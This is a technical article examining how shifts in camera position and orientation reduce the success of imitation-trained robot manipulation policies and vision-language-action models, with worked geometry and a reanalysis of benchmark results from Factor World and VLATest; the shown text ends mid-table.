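# How camera viewpoint shifts affect learned robot manipulation policies

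## Why the position of the camera matters to a learned policy

A visuomotor policy is a neural network that maps camera images, often together with the robot's own joint or gripper readings, directly to robot actions. Many laboratories now run robot arms this way, without a separate program to locate objects. The main image usually comes from a third-person camera, which views the workspace from outside the arm. Every training image shows the workspace from wherever that camera was placed. If someone later knocks the tripod or rebuilds the setup in another room, the images change although the task has not. A viewpoint shift is a difference in the camera's position or orientation between the training data and test time. A shift of a few centimetres or degrees can make a policy fail at a task it otherwise completes.

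### How a policy learns, and what goes into it

Nearly all of these policies learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through the task while a computer records the camera images and the commanded action at every time step. Training is then fairly ordinary supervised learning, in which the network receives a recorded observation oₜ and produces an action, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to bring that action closer to the recorded one, aₜ. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2022) defines the objective as minimising −log π(aₜ | oₜ) over a set of successful demonstrations, where π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the network assigns to the person's action. After training, the network runs in a loop, receiving an image, producing a movement, and then receiving the next image.

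The known weakness of this approach is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the arm to a pose that no demonstration contains, which makes the next output worse. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar et al., 2023) reduced the problem by predicting a chunk of several future actions at once. Its method, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), learns a single task from about 50 demonstrations. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) introduced the other standard small method, which refines random noise step by step into a sequence of actions.

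Larger models learn many tasks at once. RT-1, a 35-million-parameter network from Google that follows written instructions, learned from about 130,000 demonstrations gathered with 13 robots over 17 months. *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024), released in versions of 27 and 93 million parameters, learned from 800,000 episodes recorded on many kinds of robot. Other laboratories can fine-tune it (train it further) on a small set of their own demonstrations.

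A vision-language-action model, or VLA, also takes a written instruction, but its training usually starts from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from internet images and text to answer questions about pictures. This gives it broad knowledge of objects and words that no robot dataset could supply. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 970,000 robot demonstrations, which outputs each component of an action as a token, as a language model outputs a piece of a word. OpenVLA-OFT is a recipe for fine-tuning it further. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) made the model output a whole chunk of continuous actions in one pass, and its average success on the simulated LIBERO benchmark rose from 76.5 to 97.1 percent. The last of the recurring models, π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, joins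 a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to a smaller network that generates chunks of 50 actions by flow matching, a relative of diffusion (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024).

None of these networks has an input for the camera's position. π0 takes two or three images, a command and the joint angles, while OpenVLA takes one third-person image and an instruction. The omission is partly deliberate, because measuring a camera's pose is tedious and a model that depends on the measurement is harder to use elsewhere. *OpenVLA* lists the need for calibrated cameras among the limitations of earlier designs.

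The actions, however, are defined relative to the robot, usually in its base frame, a coordinate system fixed to the robot's base that stays put when the camera moves. In *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) film a demonstration with up to five cameras and, for base-frame actions, copy the same action label to every view. A policy trained on a single fixed camera never sees different views paired with the same action. The relation between image and robot is constant in its training data, so its weights can absorb that relation. As *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the network has to learn to locate the robot implicitly, from demonstrations alone, and overfits to the camera setups in them.

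### From a point in the room to a pixel

The size of the problem follows from the geometry of a pinhole camera, the standard idealisation of a real one. Let X be a point in the robot base frame. The camera's extrinsics, its position and orientation relative to the robot, consist of a rotation R and a translation t, and they convert X to camera coordinates:

(x, y, z) = R·X + t

Here z is the distance in front of the lens. The camera's intrinsics are its internal geometry, chiefly the focal length f and the image centre (c₁, c₂), both in pixels. They convert camera coordinates to a pixel (u, v):

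u = f·x/z + c₁, v = f·y/z + c₂

Because projection divides by z, a pixel determines only a ray through the room, and the point could lie anywhere along it. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, write this ray as starting at the camera centre, −Rᵀt, and running in the direction RᵀK⁻¹(u, v, 1), where K is the intrinsic matrix. To locate a point in the robot base frame, a network therefore needs f, R and t in some form, as well as a cue for distance. If training supplied only one R and one t, nothing in the data would teach the network to treat them as variables.

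A policy that still infers an object's position from its old pixel location can miss a grasp after the camera turns by only 5°. For an image 224 pixels wide, the input size of OpenVLA, and a camera with a 60° field of view, half the image spans 30°, so the focal length is f = 112 / tan 30° ≈ 194 pixels. A 5° turn moves a point at the image centre by 194 × tan 5° ≈ 17 pixels, which corresponds to 8.7 cm at a distance of 1 m. A common parallel-jaw gripper opens to about 8 cm, which leaves 2 cm of room on each side of a 4 cm block, so it would miss the block.

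Moving the camera sideways shifts near objects in the image more than distant ones. After a move of 5 cm, an object 0.8 m away shifts by 194 × 0.05 / 0.8 ≈ 12 pixels, and one 1.2 m away by only 8. No single image offset corrects both. Sliding the whole picture back by 10 pixels leaves errors of about 2 pixels in opposite directions, or roughly a centimetre at either distance. A pure rotation is easier to correct because the shift does not depend on distance, so anyone who knew the angle could warp the image back, except for the strip that has left the frame. A translation also changes which objects hide which, and warping cannot recover a surface that the camera no longer captures. Real disturbances combine translation and rotation, and researchers later tested seven models within limits of 5 cm and 5°.

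### Why some of the error can cancel

The calculation assumes that the policy converts a position in the image into a position in the room. Whether a policy does this depends largely on the kind of action it outputs.

An absolute action specifies a target, either a pose for the end-effector (the gripper at the end of the arm) in the robot base frame or a set of joint angles. A relative action, which many papers call a delta action, specifies a movement, such as 3 cm to the left and 1 cm down. *SPACE* (2026) sorts the common choices into four types, according to whether actions are absolute or relative and whether they control the joints or the end-effector. ACT outputs absolute joint targets, while Octo's training data and the LIBERO demonstrations contain only relative end-effector movements. Within a chunk, movements can be measured from different starting points. *When Do Discrete Actions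 Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) reserves "delta" for movements from one step to the next and "relative" for movements that all start from the gripper's pose at the moment of prediction.

A policy that predicts absolute end-effector targets has to locate the object in the robot's base frame, so its error can be as large as the camera's displacement. With relative movements, the policy only needs the offset from gripper to object. If the arm is visible, the gripper and object shift together in the image, so this offset changes less. For example, if the camera moves 5 cm sideways while the gripper is 0.7 m from the lens and the object is 0.8 m away, the gripper shifts by about 14 pixels and the object by about 12. The offset is then wrong by less than 2 pixels, or about 0.7 cm instead of 5 cm. This error falls to zero as the gripper reaches the object's distance from the camera.

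Robots used visual feedback to compensate for poor camera calibration long before large networks. *Visual Feedback for Hand-Eye Coordination* describes a controller that repeatedly moves the gripper in proportion to the perceived difference between gripper and target until the two coincide, no matter how poorly the cameras are calibrated. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) trained a network to do something similar in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*. The network learned to predict whether a gripper motion would end in a successful grasp from over 800,000 grasp attempts, made by robots whose cameras were in slightly different places. It used images from a single uncalibrated camera and corrected its mistakes by continuous adjustment.

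For an imitation-trained policy, the cancellation is only partial, for several reasons. One is that directions still depend on the camera. In Xie and colleagues' formula, the movement the camera records is the base-frame movement multiplied by the camera's rotation, so swinging the camera 5° around the table also turns "left" by 5°. A 10 cm reach then misses by 0.9 cm, which the policy can correct using the next image. If the camera swings 90°, "left" becomes "away", and the correction also goes in the wrong direction.

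Training does not force the network to use the gap between gripper and object. With a fixed camera, the object's pixel position and the joint angles together predict the demonstrated movement just as well. A network that locates the gripper from the joint readings and the object from the image still makes the full 5 cm error, even if its actions are relative. Executing actions in chunks also weakens the feedback, because the arm moves for a while without a new image. On LIBERO, Kim and colleagues execute all eight actions of a chunk before the model computes the next one. If the arm is out of the frame, there is no gap to measure, and Nakura and colleagues single out this case as particularly bad.

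Some evidence suggests that the type of action matters in the way this argument predicts. Jiang and colleagues converted the same simulated demonstrations into four action formats and trained policies with many camera positions. Relative end-effector actions gave the best results, and both absolute formats did noticeably worse. But relative actions seem to be easier to learn in general. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared action formats in over 13,000 real-robot trials without studying camera shifts, and relative actions also did best there. They raised the average progress score of one policy with end-effector control from 69.0 to 89.6. Part of the advantage that Jiang and colleagues measured is therefore probably unrelated to the camera, and their comparison does not show how much.

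A wrist camera sits on the arm near the gripper and moves with it. If only the third-person camera moves, the wrist image for any given pose of the arm and objects stays the same, so a policy that uses both images still has one unaffected input. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the object may be outside the wrist image early in a reach, and the network still processes the altered third-person image. Jiang and colleagues left out the wrist camera to isolate the effect on the third-person view, so results like theirs show the problem at its most severe. The LIBERO-Plus comparison of ten VLAs measures how much a wrist view helps.

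### Three ways to count the damage

Most experiments score each attempt as 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and the success rate is the average score. To describe the effect of moving the camera, researchers report the success rate after the move, the drop in success rate in percentage points, or the retention rate, which is the share of previously passed test cases that the policy still passes. These measures can lead to very different conclusions. The following example uses three invented policies, each tested on the same 100 cases before and after the camera is moved.

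| Policy | Passed before | Passed after | Passed both times | Drop | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 54 | 54 | 36 points | 60% |
| B | 50 | 25 | 20 | 25 points | 40% |
| C | 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 points | 70% |

After the camera moves, policy A has the highest success rate, followed by B and then C. Ranked from smallest to largest percentage-point drop, the order is reversed. C also has the highest retention, followed by A and then B. C looks robust on these last two measures because it rarely succeeded before the move, but A would be the better choice for actual work. B's success rate halved, but its retention is 40 percent rather than 50 because five of its 25 passes after the move are cases it had failed before.

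Retention makes sense only if the test cases match before and after the camera moves. This is easy in simulation, where Jiang and colleagues fix the random seeds so that every policy faces identical starting conditions. On a real robot, somebody has to put the objects back on marked spots. Real trials are also few. The same team ran 1,500 simulated attempts per setting for most of its policies, but 21 on the physical arm. With 21 attempts and a true success rate of one half, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a measured drop of 10 points may be due to chance alone.

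## RT-1 and Factor World: camera position as the hardest change in 2023

Before 2023, researchers knew that learned policies break when a scene changes, but many of their tests changed several things at once. Brohan and colleagues had found that a new kitchen countertop hurt RT-1 more than extra objects on a familiar one. A new countertop can differ in height as well as appearance, so this result doesn't show which difference was responsible. *KitchenShift* (Xing, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) separated the changes in simulation. It trained imitation policies on a multi-stage kitchen task, then altered the lighting, the camera view or the orientation of an object, and found that the policies were not robust to these changes. The benchmark covered seven kinds of change, with fewer than ten versions of each, and did not use a physical robot.

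In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of each kind of change, which they call a factor, separately on a real robot and then repeated the comparison in a larger simulation. Of the five factors they tested on the robot, a new camera pose reduced performance the most.

### Picking up a can with the head turned

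The robot was a mobile manipulator with one seven-jointed arm, a wheeled base and a head that held the cameras. The cameras moved with the base, and their pose relative to it depended on how the head was turned. The policy used the RT-1 architecture. It received the last six images and an instruction, and it output movements of the arm, gripper and base.

The training set contained over 115,000 demonstrations of 13 skills, with more than 100 objects, on three tables in three locations. The robot's base started each episode from a random position, but its head always had the same orientation. The training images therefore showed the tables from many slightly different places, but the camera's pose relative to the base never changed.

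Xie and colleagues tested six picking tasks, such as "pick pepsi can", on top of a cabinet. They changed the lighting with coloured LED lamps and swapped the distractors, the other objects around the target. They put patterned paper on the cabinet top to change the table texture, and on an acrylic wall behind it to change the background. To change the camera pose, they turned the robot's head to two new orientations, which they show in photographs without giving angles. Turning the head mostly rotates the camera, so the real-robot result concerns the camera's orientation more than its position, although the paper states its main result in terms of camera positions.

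Each setting received 12 attempts, two per task. The counts below follow from the published success rates and the number of settings. The last column gives the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with each count, calculated by Wilson's method.

| Change | Settings | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11 of 12 | 91.7% | 65–99% |
| New background | 3 | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 75–96% |
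| New lighting | 2 | 20 of 24 | 83.3% | 64–93% |
| New distractors | 3 | 29 of 36 | 80.6% | 65–90% |
| New table texture | 3 | 19 of 36 | 52.8% | 37–68% |
| New head orientation | 2 | 11 of 24 | 45.8% | 28–65% |

The same patterned paper barely mattered on the wall but led to a drop of nearly 40 points on the cabinet, so an unfamiliar pattern somewhere in the image was evidently not enough to cause failure.

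### What 24 attempts can support

The study included 1,440 real-robot attempts, but they were spread over 20 settings and six versions of the policy, so the camera figure is based on only 24. That is enough to show that turning the robot's head hurt performance, with success falling from 11 of 12 attempts to 11 of 24. If turning the head made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 1% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

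The order of the last two rows is much less certain. Two more successful grasps would have raised the camera figure to 54.2 percent, above the figure for table textures. The data support a gap between an easy group (background, lighting, distractors) and a hard group (table texture, camera), but they do not settle the order within either group.

The intervals also reflect only random variation between attempts at the two orientations that Xie and colleagues chose. Success might have barely dropped with a smaller turn or fallen to zero with a larger one. The other factors have the same problem, and there is no common scale for comparing degrees of head rotation with sheets of patterned paper, so any ranking depends on how strongly the experimenters changed each factor.

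The difficulty ranking also depends on the training data. Xie and colleagues attribute the camera result to the single head pose in their dataset, which had a good deal of variety in backgrounds. A dataset with many camera poses and a single background could produce a different order.

The policy often failed even though it used relative actions, which should help. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a controller to imitate this robot. It treats each arm action as a movement from the gripper's current pose and accepts three actions a second. With 11 successes in 24 attempts, the cancellation that relative actions allow seems to have happened only some of the time, though Xie and colleagues do not report how the failed attempts went wrong.

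### Camera ranges of a few centimetres in simulation

To vary the camera in controlled steps, Xie and colleagues built Factor World, a set of 19 simulated tasks with 11 adjustable factors, on top of the existing Meta World benchmark. They experimented on three of the tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block from one bin to another, and opening a door. A scripted program with access to the objects' true positions produced the demonstrations. The policy was a small convolutional network, far simpler than RT-1. It received 84 × 84 pixel images and the gripper's position, and it output the desired change in that position.

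Their measure is the generalization gap, P_T − P_F, where P_T is the success rate in the training environments and P_F is the success rate after factor F changes. A gap of 0.4 is a drop of 40 percentage points.

In the simulated experiment, unlike the real one, the training data contained several camera poses. Each training environment was one random draw of every factor, including the camera, and a dataset contained 5, 20, 50 or 100 environments. For the test, Xie and colleagues drew 100 new values of a single factor. The test camera poses were therefore new but came from the same range as the training poses, whereas the turned head on the real robot was outside anything in the data.

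The camera moved by up to 2.5 cm in each direction along each axis in the narrow range, 5 cm in the medium range and 7.5 cm in the wide range, around a table measuring 70 × 40 cm. Its orientation also varied, with the ranges applied to the four components of a quaternion, a standard way of writing a rotation. A change of 0.025 in one component turns the camera by up to about 3°.

The gap roughly doubled as the range widened in these equal steps. Xie and colleagues conclude that a laboratory can gain a lot by keeping its camera as still as possible, and that covering a wider range may require training data from many more camera poses.

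Training in more varied environments closed most of the gap. In the narrow range, the largest gap for any factor fell from 0.4 with 5 training environments to less than 0.1 with 100. The 0.4 is the maximum over all factors, so it is only an upper limit for the camera, but the camera was among the hardest factors here as well. The improvement came from spreading the same number of demonstrations over more environments. The block-to-goal task, for example, always used 2,000 demonstrations, which is 400 per environment with 5 environments and 20 with 100.

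The gap P_T − P_F can shrink partly because a policy gets worse in its training environments. This happened to some policies as the number of training environments grew. But success in the changed environments also rose, so the policies did become more robust.

The simulated ranking broadly matched the real one. Table texture and camera position were again harder than background, lighting and distractors. Object texture, which the robot tests did not include, was about as hard as camera position. Backgrounds were harder than lighting and distractors in simulation but easier than both on the robot, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the variety of backgrounds in the real data.

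Factor World also changed factors in pairs, and most pairs were no harder than the harder of the two factors alone. In simulation, 16 of the 21 pairs had a success rate within 6 percent of the rate for the harder factor. On the robot, the success rate was 52.8 percent with a new table texture alone, 55.6 percent with a new texture and a new background, and 50.0 percent with a new texture and new distractors. The robot tests did not combine a turned head with any other change.

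In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) varied five factors in Factor World, including camera position. Policies trained on demonstrations that covered each value of two factors at least once could usually handle unseen combinations of those values. At least in simulation, a laboratory may therefore not need a demonstration for every combination of camera pose and table.

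### Why random cropping imitates a turned camera

Xie and colleagues trained four versions of the real-robot policy: one with no image augmentation, one with random changes of colour and contrast (plus some noise and blanked-out patches), one with random crops, and one with both. For the random crops, the training program cut a window of 300 × 300 pixels from each of the policy's six input images, choosing a random position separately for each, and left the recorded action unchanged. In Factor World, the program instead padded each image by 4 pixels on every side and cut out a window of the original size, which shifted the contents by up to 4 pixels in each direction.

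Sliding the crop window shifts every point in the image by the same number of pixels, which is nearly the effect of a small camera rotation. With the 60° field of view from the earlier example, a 4-pixel slide in Factor World's 84-pixel images corresponds to a turn of about 3°. Each crop is roughly an extra demonstration from a slightly turned camera, and its action label is still correct because the arm should move the same way.

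Random cropping probably also discourages the network from linking each pixel position to a particular reach. When the image shifts, the same pixel position appears with different reaches, while the gap between gripper and object stays the same in every crop. This would push the network to rely on that gap, which remains a useful cue when the camera moves. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

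Cropping imitates a change in camera position poorly because it shifts near and distant objects by the same amount, reveals no hidden surfaces, and never tilts the horizon.

On the robot, cropping improved the results for several factors, most of all for new camera poses and new table textures. The improvement on textures surprised Xie and colleagues, since cropping leaves textures unchanged. How much cropping helped with the camera is unclear because two papers label the same results differently. Xie and colleagues state that the figures in the table above come from the policy with both augmentations. Li and colleagues, who reprint the real-robot results, list the same five drops under the policy without augmentation and give the augmented policy a smaller camera drop of 37.5 points. Under either labeling, the augmented policy still lost at least 37 points when the head turned.

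### Image pretraining and robot data from other tasks

Another possible remedy was to start from a network already trained to process images. Factor World tested two: R3M, trained on videos of people doing everyday things, and CLIP, trained to match internet images with their captions. Neither was pretrained on robot data. Policies built on them did well in the training environments but much worse under many of the changes. R3M generalised poorly to almost everything except new distractors. CLIP did about as well as a small network trained from scratch, with an advantage only on new object textures.

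These are single encoders under a small policy, so they are weak evidence about the much larger pretrained models that followed. They do show that an encoder's general ability to recognise objects does not automatically make the policy work from a new viewpoint. The encoder can detect a can in both views, but the policy still has to locate it relative to the arm.

Robot data from other tasks was more useful. Of the real demonstrations, 35.2 percent came from the same kind of scene as the tests, and the rest showed other tasks, such as opening a fridge or working a cereal dispenser. A policy trained without the other-task demonstrations matched the policy trained on all the data on the six original tasks but did worse under every kind of change.

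To test whether the variety of the data or simply its larger amount made the difference, Xie and colleagues randomly cut the full dataset down to the size of the same-scene set. The resulting policy had far fewer relevant picking demonstrations but did about as well as the same-scene policy under most changes. The main exception was new distractors, where it scored 44.4 percent against the same-scene policy's 75.0 percent.

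The extra demonstrations may have helped with camera shifts by showing the arm and the objects in more places within the image, which would make the network rely less on any one layout. They cannot have helped by showing other camera poses, because the head orientation is the same throughout the dataset.

### Later tests of the ordering

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in a simulation built to look like the real robot's surroundings, with two RT-1 policies and the same five factors. Changing the camera again caused the largest average drop for both policies. The policy listed as trained without augmentation lost 47 points on average when the camera tilted and 14 when the table texture changed. Its success rate at picking up a can fell from 92 percent to 5 percent with the camera tilted lower and to 28 percent with it tilted higher.

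Results varied a lot around the average. When the same policy had to move one object near another, its success rate fell only from 47 to 43 percent with the higher view, but to 12 percent with the lower one. The augmented policy did worse at picking up the can from the higher view than from the lower one. Two camera poses are clearly too few to represent all of them. The study reuses the real-robot figures from 2023, so its only new confirmation comes from simulation.

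*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) reports an independent physical test of three VLAs (OpenVLA, its smaller relative MiniVLA, and a reimplementation of π0). All three models were pretrained on Bridge V2, a large public robot dataset, and then trained further on demonstrations from the test scene. The four tasks were putting a carrot on a plate, putting a knife on a plate, turning a pot upright and putting a plate in a sink. Each model had five attempts at each task under each condition, and the table combines the results of all three models.

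| Change | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 of 60 | 85% |
| New plate colour | 31 of 45 | 69% |
| New distractors | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| New sink colour | 32 of 60 | 53% |
| New camera pose | 8 of 60 | 13% |

The order is the same as in 2023, with distractors easier than a changed work surface and the camera hardest. The gap between the surface and camera results is now 40 points instead of 7, which is too large to be explained by chance. OpenVLA succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the original camera pose and in none of 20 with a new one. MiniVLA dropped from 19 successes to 3, and π0 from 18 to 5. All five of π0's successes with the new pose came in the knife task, where it never failed, so the effect of the same pose change varied sharply between tasks. Pretraining OpenVLA on a much larger mixture of robot data improved other results but did not significantly improve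 performance from new viewpoints.

Other later work supports only part of the 2023 ranking or qualifies it. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) dropped background changes from their experiments on a real Franka arm because these had a negligible effect in their setup, which agrees with the easy end of the ranking. *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), a simulated benchmark, ranks the factors differently.

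In simulation, *RoboLab* (2026) shifted the wrist and external cameras at random and estimated which displacements were compatible with success. For every policy tested, success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal pose, while the external camera could move further. A policy with both views may therefore tolerate a displaced external camera better than RT-1, which had only a head camera, tolerated a turned head, as long as the wrist camera stays in place.

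## Seven models tested with the camera moved up to 5 cm and 5°

On physical robots, researchers have tested only a few hand-picked new camera poses, with a few dozen attempts. In simulation, they can test thousands of random poses. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in simulation for *VLATest*. They reran the test cases that each model had passed with the default camera, this time moving the camera up to 5 cm and rotating it up to 5° around each axis. The models passed 34.0 percent of these cases again. Under changed lighting, they passed 61.3 percent.

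Moving the camera certainly hurt most of these models. But 34.0 percent is a retention rate, which here also depends heavily on how repeatable each model's behaviour is and on which tasks the model could do in the first place.

### Scenes from a random generator

VLATest is a fuzzer, a program that finds failures by running a system on many random inputs. Each input is a tabletop scene. The program draws the target objects from a set of 18, adds up to three distractors, and places everything at random with at least 15 cm between objects. It discards combinations that make no sense, such as an apple on top of a ball. It can also change the brightness and the camera's position and orientation.

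Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes for each of four tasks. Depending on the task, the robot had to pick up an object and keep it raised at least 2 cm for five frames, move one object to within 5 cm of another, put one object on another, or put one object inside another. The scenes ran in SIMPLER, the simulator from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. It is used to test policies trained on real robot data.

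Three of the seven models are copies of RT-1 saved after roughly 1,000, 58,000 and 400,000 training steps. RT-1-X has the same architecture but was trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. The other three are OpenVLA and the two sizes of Octo. Wang and colleagues classify all seven as vision-language-action models (VLAs), although only OpenVLA started from a vision-language model.

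Across all models and tasks, 1,434 attempts succeeded with the default camera. Wang and colleagues re-ran each one three times, with a new random camera pose each time, for 4,302 runs. They checked that the whole scene stayed in view even at the extreme poses. Because the camera could rotate up to 5° about each of three axes, it could turn by almost 9° in total, and it turned by more than about 5° in half of the runs. It moved about 2.5 cm on average. For lighting, they multiplied the brightness by a random factor between 1/20 and 20.

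The table shows how many cases each model passed before and after the camera moved. The "still passed" figures are averages over the three re-runs.

| Model | Passed, default camera | Still passed, camera moved | Retention, camera | Retention, lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-400k | 444 | 202.3 | 45.6% | 58.8% |
| RT-1-58k | 391 | 148.3 | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| OpenVLA | 217 | 68.0 | 31.3% | 82.5% |
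| RT-1-1k | 21 | 5.0 | 23.8% | 70.0% |
| RT-1-X | 279 | 57.0 | 20.4% | 56.6% |
| Octo-base | 28 | 2.7 | 9.6% | 19.3% |
| Octo-small | 54 | 4.9 | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| All | 1,434 | 488.2 | 34.0% | 61.3% |

Three of these percentages differ from the published ones, which contain arithmetic errors. RT-1-58k passed 282 picking cases and 109 cases of moving one object near another, for a total of 391. Wang and colleagues list 491 and calculate a retention of 30.2 percent from it, but only 391 fits their overall total of 1,434. The correct retention is 37.9 percent, which puts the model above OpenVLA. The same error lowers RT-1-58k's published lighting retention to 51.1 percent, and a separate error lowers OpenVLA's published lighting retention to 77.9 percent. The overall figures of 34.0 and 61.3 percent are correct. The RT-1-58k error was already in the first version of the study, *Towards Testing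 and Evaluating Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2024).

### Most attempts had already failed

The seven models made 28,000 attempts with the default camera and succeeded in 5.1 percent of them. On picking, the easiest task, they averaged 12.8 percent, and the best model, RT-1-400k, reached 34.4 percent. They averaged 0.5 percent on putting one object inside another.

The same kinds of models do far better in SIMPLER's own scenes, where a fully trained RT-1 picked up a Coke can in 85.7 percent of attempts and Octo-base in 17.0 percent. In VLATest, Octo-base completed none of the 1,000 picking scenes. SIMPLER's picking test uses a single can, placed on a regular grid with no distractors, so VLATest's random scenes are probably much harder.

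The 34.0 percent therefore describes only the small set of scenes that a model passed before the camera moved. Wang and colleagues did not re-run the other 26,566, some of which a model might have passed with the camera moved. Passing just 1 percent of them would add 266 passes to the 488 in the table. The study therefore shows that the success rate after the move was at least 1.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent before, but not that it fell to a third of its earlier value.

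Wang and colleagues also don't break the camera result down by the size of the shift, although they do this for lighting. The published averages therefore don't show whether a 1° turn does any harm, though the underlying data could.

### What happens if the camera stays where it was

Re-running only the scenes a model passed can produce a low retention rate even when nothing has changed. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of success on 100 of 1,000 scenes and no chance on the rest. It passes about 50 on the first run, and about 25 of those 50 when they are repeated with the camera in the same place. Retention is about 50 percent, although the model's success rate over all 1,000 scenes is still about 5 percent.

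More generally, let p be the model's chance of passing a particular scene on any one run. A scene enters the re-test with probability p and then passes again with probability p, so the expected retention with no change at all is

average of p² / average of p

This equals 100 percent only if the model either always passes or always fails in each scene. The more its results depend on chance, the lower the percentage.

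Wang and colleagues report no re-run of the passed cases with the default camera, which is the obvious control. They ran each scene only once per model and argue that this matters little because they wanted to measure overall performance, not the outcome of any single scene. That is reasonable for a success rate over 1,000 scenes, but it is a problem for retention because one lucky pass is enough to include a scene in the re-test.

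The problem should be worst for Octo. Ghosh and colleagues built it to generate actions from random noise, as Diffusion Policy does, so the same image can lead to different movements. For this reason, Li and colleagues averaged Octo's results over three random seeds in SIMPLER, but did not do so for the other models.

### An accidental control in the lighting results

The lighting test fills part of the gap. The next table splits both tests by task and separates Octo from the other five models.

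| Task | Cases, five other models | Retention, camera | Retention, lighting | Cases, two Octo models | Retention, camera | Retention, lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 887 | 41% | 46% | 8 | 4% | 0% |
| Move near | 402 | 27% | 99% | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| Put on | 47 | 8% | 97% | 32 | 8% | 28% |
| Put in | 16 | 6% | 94% | 21 | 3% | 8% |

Outside the picking task, the five other models again passed about 460 of their 465 cases in the lighting test. OpenVLA failed 38 of its 59 picking cases when the brightness changed by a factor of up to 20, but it failed none of its 158 cases in the other tasks in any of the three re-runs. The most likely explanation for this difference is that the lighting change hardly altered the images in those tasks. If so, these runs are close to the missing control, because they repeat the same cases with nearly unchanged images.

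For the five models, the conclusion holds even if the lighting change did work, since it would hardly have made them more consistent. Repetition alone accounts for a loss of at most about 1 percent of their cases in these tasks. With the camera moved, they kept only 115 of the same 465 cases, or 25 percent, so nearly all of that loss must come from the changed camera images. A shift of a few centimetres and degrees was enough to spoil about three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

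Octo's results are very different. Of the 74 cases it had passed on the same three tasks, it passed about 15 again in the lighting test and 7 with the camera moved. In the move-near task, it passed 4 of 21 again in both tests. If the lighting change had little effect, Octo fails about 80 percent of its previously passed cases on a second attempt, and the camera shift roughly halves the rest. Some of the loss could still come from sensitivity to light, and only a re-run with nothing changed would settle this.

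This also weakens the comparison between camera and lighting. The overall gap of 34.0 to 61.3 percent comes almost entirely from the three tasks in which the lighting change may have had little effect. In picking, where lighting clearly had an effect, all seven models together kept 41 percent of their cases with the camera moved and 45 percent under new lighting. RT-1-400k did slightly better with the camera moved (52 percent) than under new lighting (47 percent). A 20-fold change in brightness is a harsh test, and it is hard to say what size of camera shift would be equally harsh.

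The simulator may have affected the camera result too. To make its images look real, SIMPLER can paste a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated arm and objects. Li and colleagues warn that this works only for a fixed camera. If the virtual camera turns and the photograph doesn't, the arm and objects shift in the image while the table stays still. For their own camera tests, Li and colleagues used rooms modelled in 3D. Wang and colleagues chose a version of the simulator with realistic images, but they don't explain how they kept the background consistent. If they didn't, some of the measured loss would not occur with a real camera.

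### Did Octo do worse because it saw less data?

Wang and colleagues suggest that Octo came last because it learned from only about 65,000 demonstrations, compared with 130,000 to 160,000 for the other models. But Ghosh and colleagues report training Octo on 800,000 episodes, roughly six times the size of RT-1's training set.

The RT-1 results do not fit the explanation either. All three copies learned from the same demonstrations, but their retention rates range from 23.8 to 45.6 percent. The copy with the least training had the lowest rate, and it passed only 21 cases to begin with.

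The mix of tasks better explains the gap between the two Octo models and the other five. Putting one object on or into another made up 53 of the 82 cases that the Octo models passed, but only 63 of the other models' 1,352. The three other models that passed any such cases (RT-1-400k, RT-1-X and OpenVLA) each kept a smaller share of them than of their picking or move-near cases, perhaps because the robot has to locate two objects and let go of one at the right spot. If Octo had matched the other five models' rate on each task, it would have kept about 13 of its 82 cases, or 16 percent. It kept between 7 and 8, or 9 percent. The other five models kept 36 percent overall, so the task mix explains about three quarters of the gap.

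The remaining difference is about five cases, which Octo's randomness could easily produce. The samples are also small. With 28 passed cases, Octo-base's retention of 9.6 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 26 percent. VLATest therefore gives little reason to think that Octo is more sensitive to the camera than the other models, and no evidence that the number of demonstrations caused the difference.

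### OpenVLA against a much smaller model

OpenVLA's retention was 31.3 percent, lower than RT-1-400k's 45.6 percent, even though OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters and RT-1-400k has 35 million. OpenVLA's pretraining did not give it an overall advantage in this test, although Wang and colleagues had expected models pretrained on large image collections to cope with different camera angles.

The task mixture complicates this comparison too. Picking accounts for 344 of RT-1-400k's 444 passed cases but only 59 of OpenVLA's 217. The two models also rank differently depending on the task:

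| Task | RT-1-400k | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 180.3 of 344 (52%) | 20.7 of 59 (35%) |
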